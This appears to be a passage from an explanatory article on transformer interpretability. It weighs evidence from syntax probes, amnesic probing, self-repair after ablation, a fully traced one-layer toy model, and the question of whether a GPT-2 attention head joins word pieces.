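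### Probe accuracy and grammatical performance

If models use the grammatical information that probes find, models with higher probe accuracy might also do better on grammar tests. Agarwal and colleagues checked this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three syntax probes on the residual stream and compared the probes' accuracy with the models' accuracy on BLiMP's 67 test sets, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. The slope in the table is how many points BLiMP accuracy rises for each additional point of probe accuracy.

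| Probe | Slope | p-value | Variation explained (adjusted $R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the parse tree | 0.133 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Same, with an orthogonal matrix | 0.127 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Parent of each word | 0.000 | 1.00 | −0.03 |

None of the slopes is statistically significant. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only one showed a significant link: agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to, and only for the two distance probes. Agarwal and colleagues are wary of this result because a control probe they had trained to recover similarities in word meaning also predicted performance on irregular word forms. An isolated correlation can therefore arise without syntax being involved.

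They then checked, sentence by sentence on four difficult test sets, whether the probe found the link that matters, such as the one between subject and verb, in the same sentences that the model got right. On three of the four sets, the two outcomes agreed only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as two coin flips would.

A high probe score is poor evidence that a model is good at grammar. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not predict performance at all, but with 32 models they can't rule out a modest link. The result also doesn't show that the models ignore the information the probes detect. Every model might have enough of it that small differences in probe scores wouldn't matter. Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions, so they can't tell whether the models use this information.

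### Removing information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly. They removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured how its predictions changed. One common way to remove a property works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, and call its direction $w$.
2. Remove that direction from every vector: $x' = x - \dfrac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$.
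3. Train a new probe on the results, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered vectors.

*Amnesic Probing* tests whether a model relies on a property by removing the directions that a linear probe uses to predict it. If the model relied on the property, its predictions should get worse. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property from BERT and how much the property mattered for BERT's task. This is good evidence that information can be present without being important. But the removed directions may also contain other information, and losing that could be what makes the predictions worse. A fair comparison removes the same number of random directions.

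Removing a property from the residual stream changes a head's queries, keys and values. Removing the property's direction from the keys alone is a better test of a claim about matching, because it changes how much the head attends to each token but not the information it would copy from that token.

A missing effect is harder to interpret, because the rest of the model can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so could train a model to work with parts missing.

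Some of the compensation is just rescaling by the final normalization. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines head 10 in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. This model's attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel, so only the final normalization can compensate for removing the head. Setting the head's output to zero can even raise the correct token's score when the head contributes positively to it. For example, if the contributions to that score total 6, including 1 from this head, and normalization divides them by 10, the score is 0.6. If removing the head lowers the divisor to 8, the remaining 5 gives a score of 0.625.

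GPT-2's eleven later attention layers can compensate for a change in the first. The best way to prevent this is to hold the other components fixed, as Millière and Buckner's definition of a direct cause also requires. Replacing a head's output with its output on another text also disturbs the normalization less than replacing it with zero.

When Gupta and colleagues shrank the weaker key directions during training, attention became sharper, but even a clear effect like this doesn't show which tokens a head matches.

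### A model small enough to follow completely

In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a model whose computation one can follow from embedding to output. It has one layer, one head and 12 tokens (the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign). After each plus sign, it has to output the most recent even number. Outside the feed-forward block's hidden layer, every internal vector has two entries and can be plotted on a plane. With 12 tokens and 8 positions, the head can receive only 96 different input vectors.

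At the start of training the model got about 90% of the constrained predictions wrong, and by the end almost none. The plus sign's query scores even numbers above odd ones, and among even numbers it scores later positions higher. Neither preference would be enough alone. In the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the final plus sign has to attend more to the 6 than to the more recent odd numbers, 9 and 5, or to either of the earlier 4s.

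Mahajne and Moldwin traced this sequence through the model. The final plus sign attends mostly to the 6, so the head's output is almost identical to the 6's value vector. The model adds this output to the plus sign's own embedding, and the sum falls in the part of the plane where the output network predicts 6.

This covers the first four premises. The trained model far outperforms the untrained one, the scores are complete and include position, the 6 scores higher than its competitors, and the information from the 6 determines the prediction. Mahajne and Moldwin traced the model without altering it, but they also mapped the output for every point on the plane, so one can work out what the model would predict if attention had delivered a different value vector. This comes close to establishing the fifth premise.

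The researchers studied one trained model from one random seed, and they acknowledge that another model might use a different arrangement. They also knew the rule in advance because they had chosen it. Nobody has such a rule for a head in GPT-2, and even the description of that head's task is a guess.

### Does head 7 join word pieces?

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good for head 7. Its high score on the bigram test has no frequency baseline for comparison, but frequency can't easily explain matches like " sap" for "iens", so the head almost certainly encodes some real pairs.

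These pairs are in the token term, which is only one part of the score. The other parts are unlikely to cancel the match, because they favour nearby tokens and rarer ones, and " sap" in "sapiens" is both. One could confirm this by calculating the full score for a few thousand split words at ordinary positions, using only the weights.

The third premise is plausible because head 7's short window means a match competes with few other tokens. But nobody seems to have counted how often the second piece of a word attends mostly to the first.

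Much less is known about what the head moves. If "iens" attends to " sap", the head adds some transformed version of " sap" to the residual stream at "iens". No one seems to have measured the length of that vector for word pieces or identified which later components use it. Head 7 also matches "North" with " Korea", and its short window would bring in the previous token to some extent even without a match. The head may therefore pass on the recent context of every token, in which case "joins word pieces" would describe one of its uses rather than its function.

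No published intervention tests head 7 on split words, so the fifth premise is open. Switching the head off could mislead in either direction. Heads 3 and 4, which also attend mainly to the last few tokens, might compensate, or performance could drop because the model loses context unrelated to word pieces. A more specific test would lower only the score between " sap" and "iens" to that of an unrelated pair. It would do this in heads 4 and 7 together, since both rank " sap" first. If GPT-2 then predicts the text after "sapiens" less well, and the same change to a pair like "of the" does little harm, the match between " sap" and "iens" matters for joining the word.
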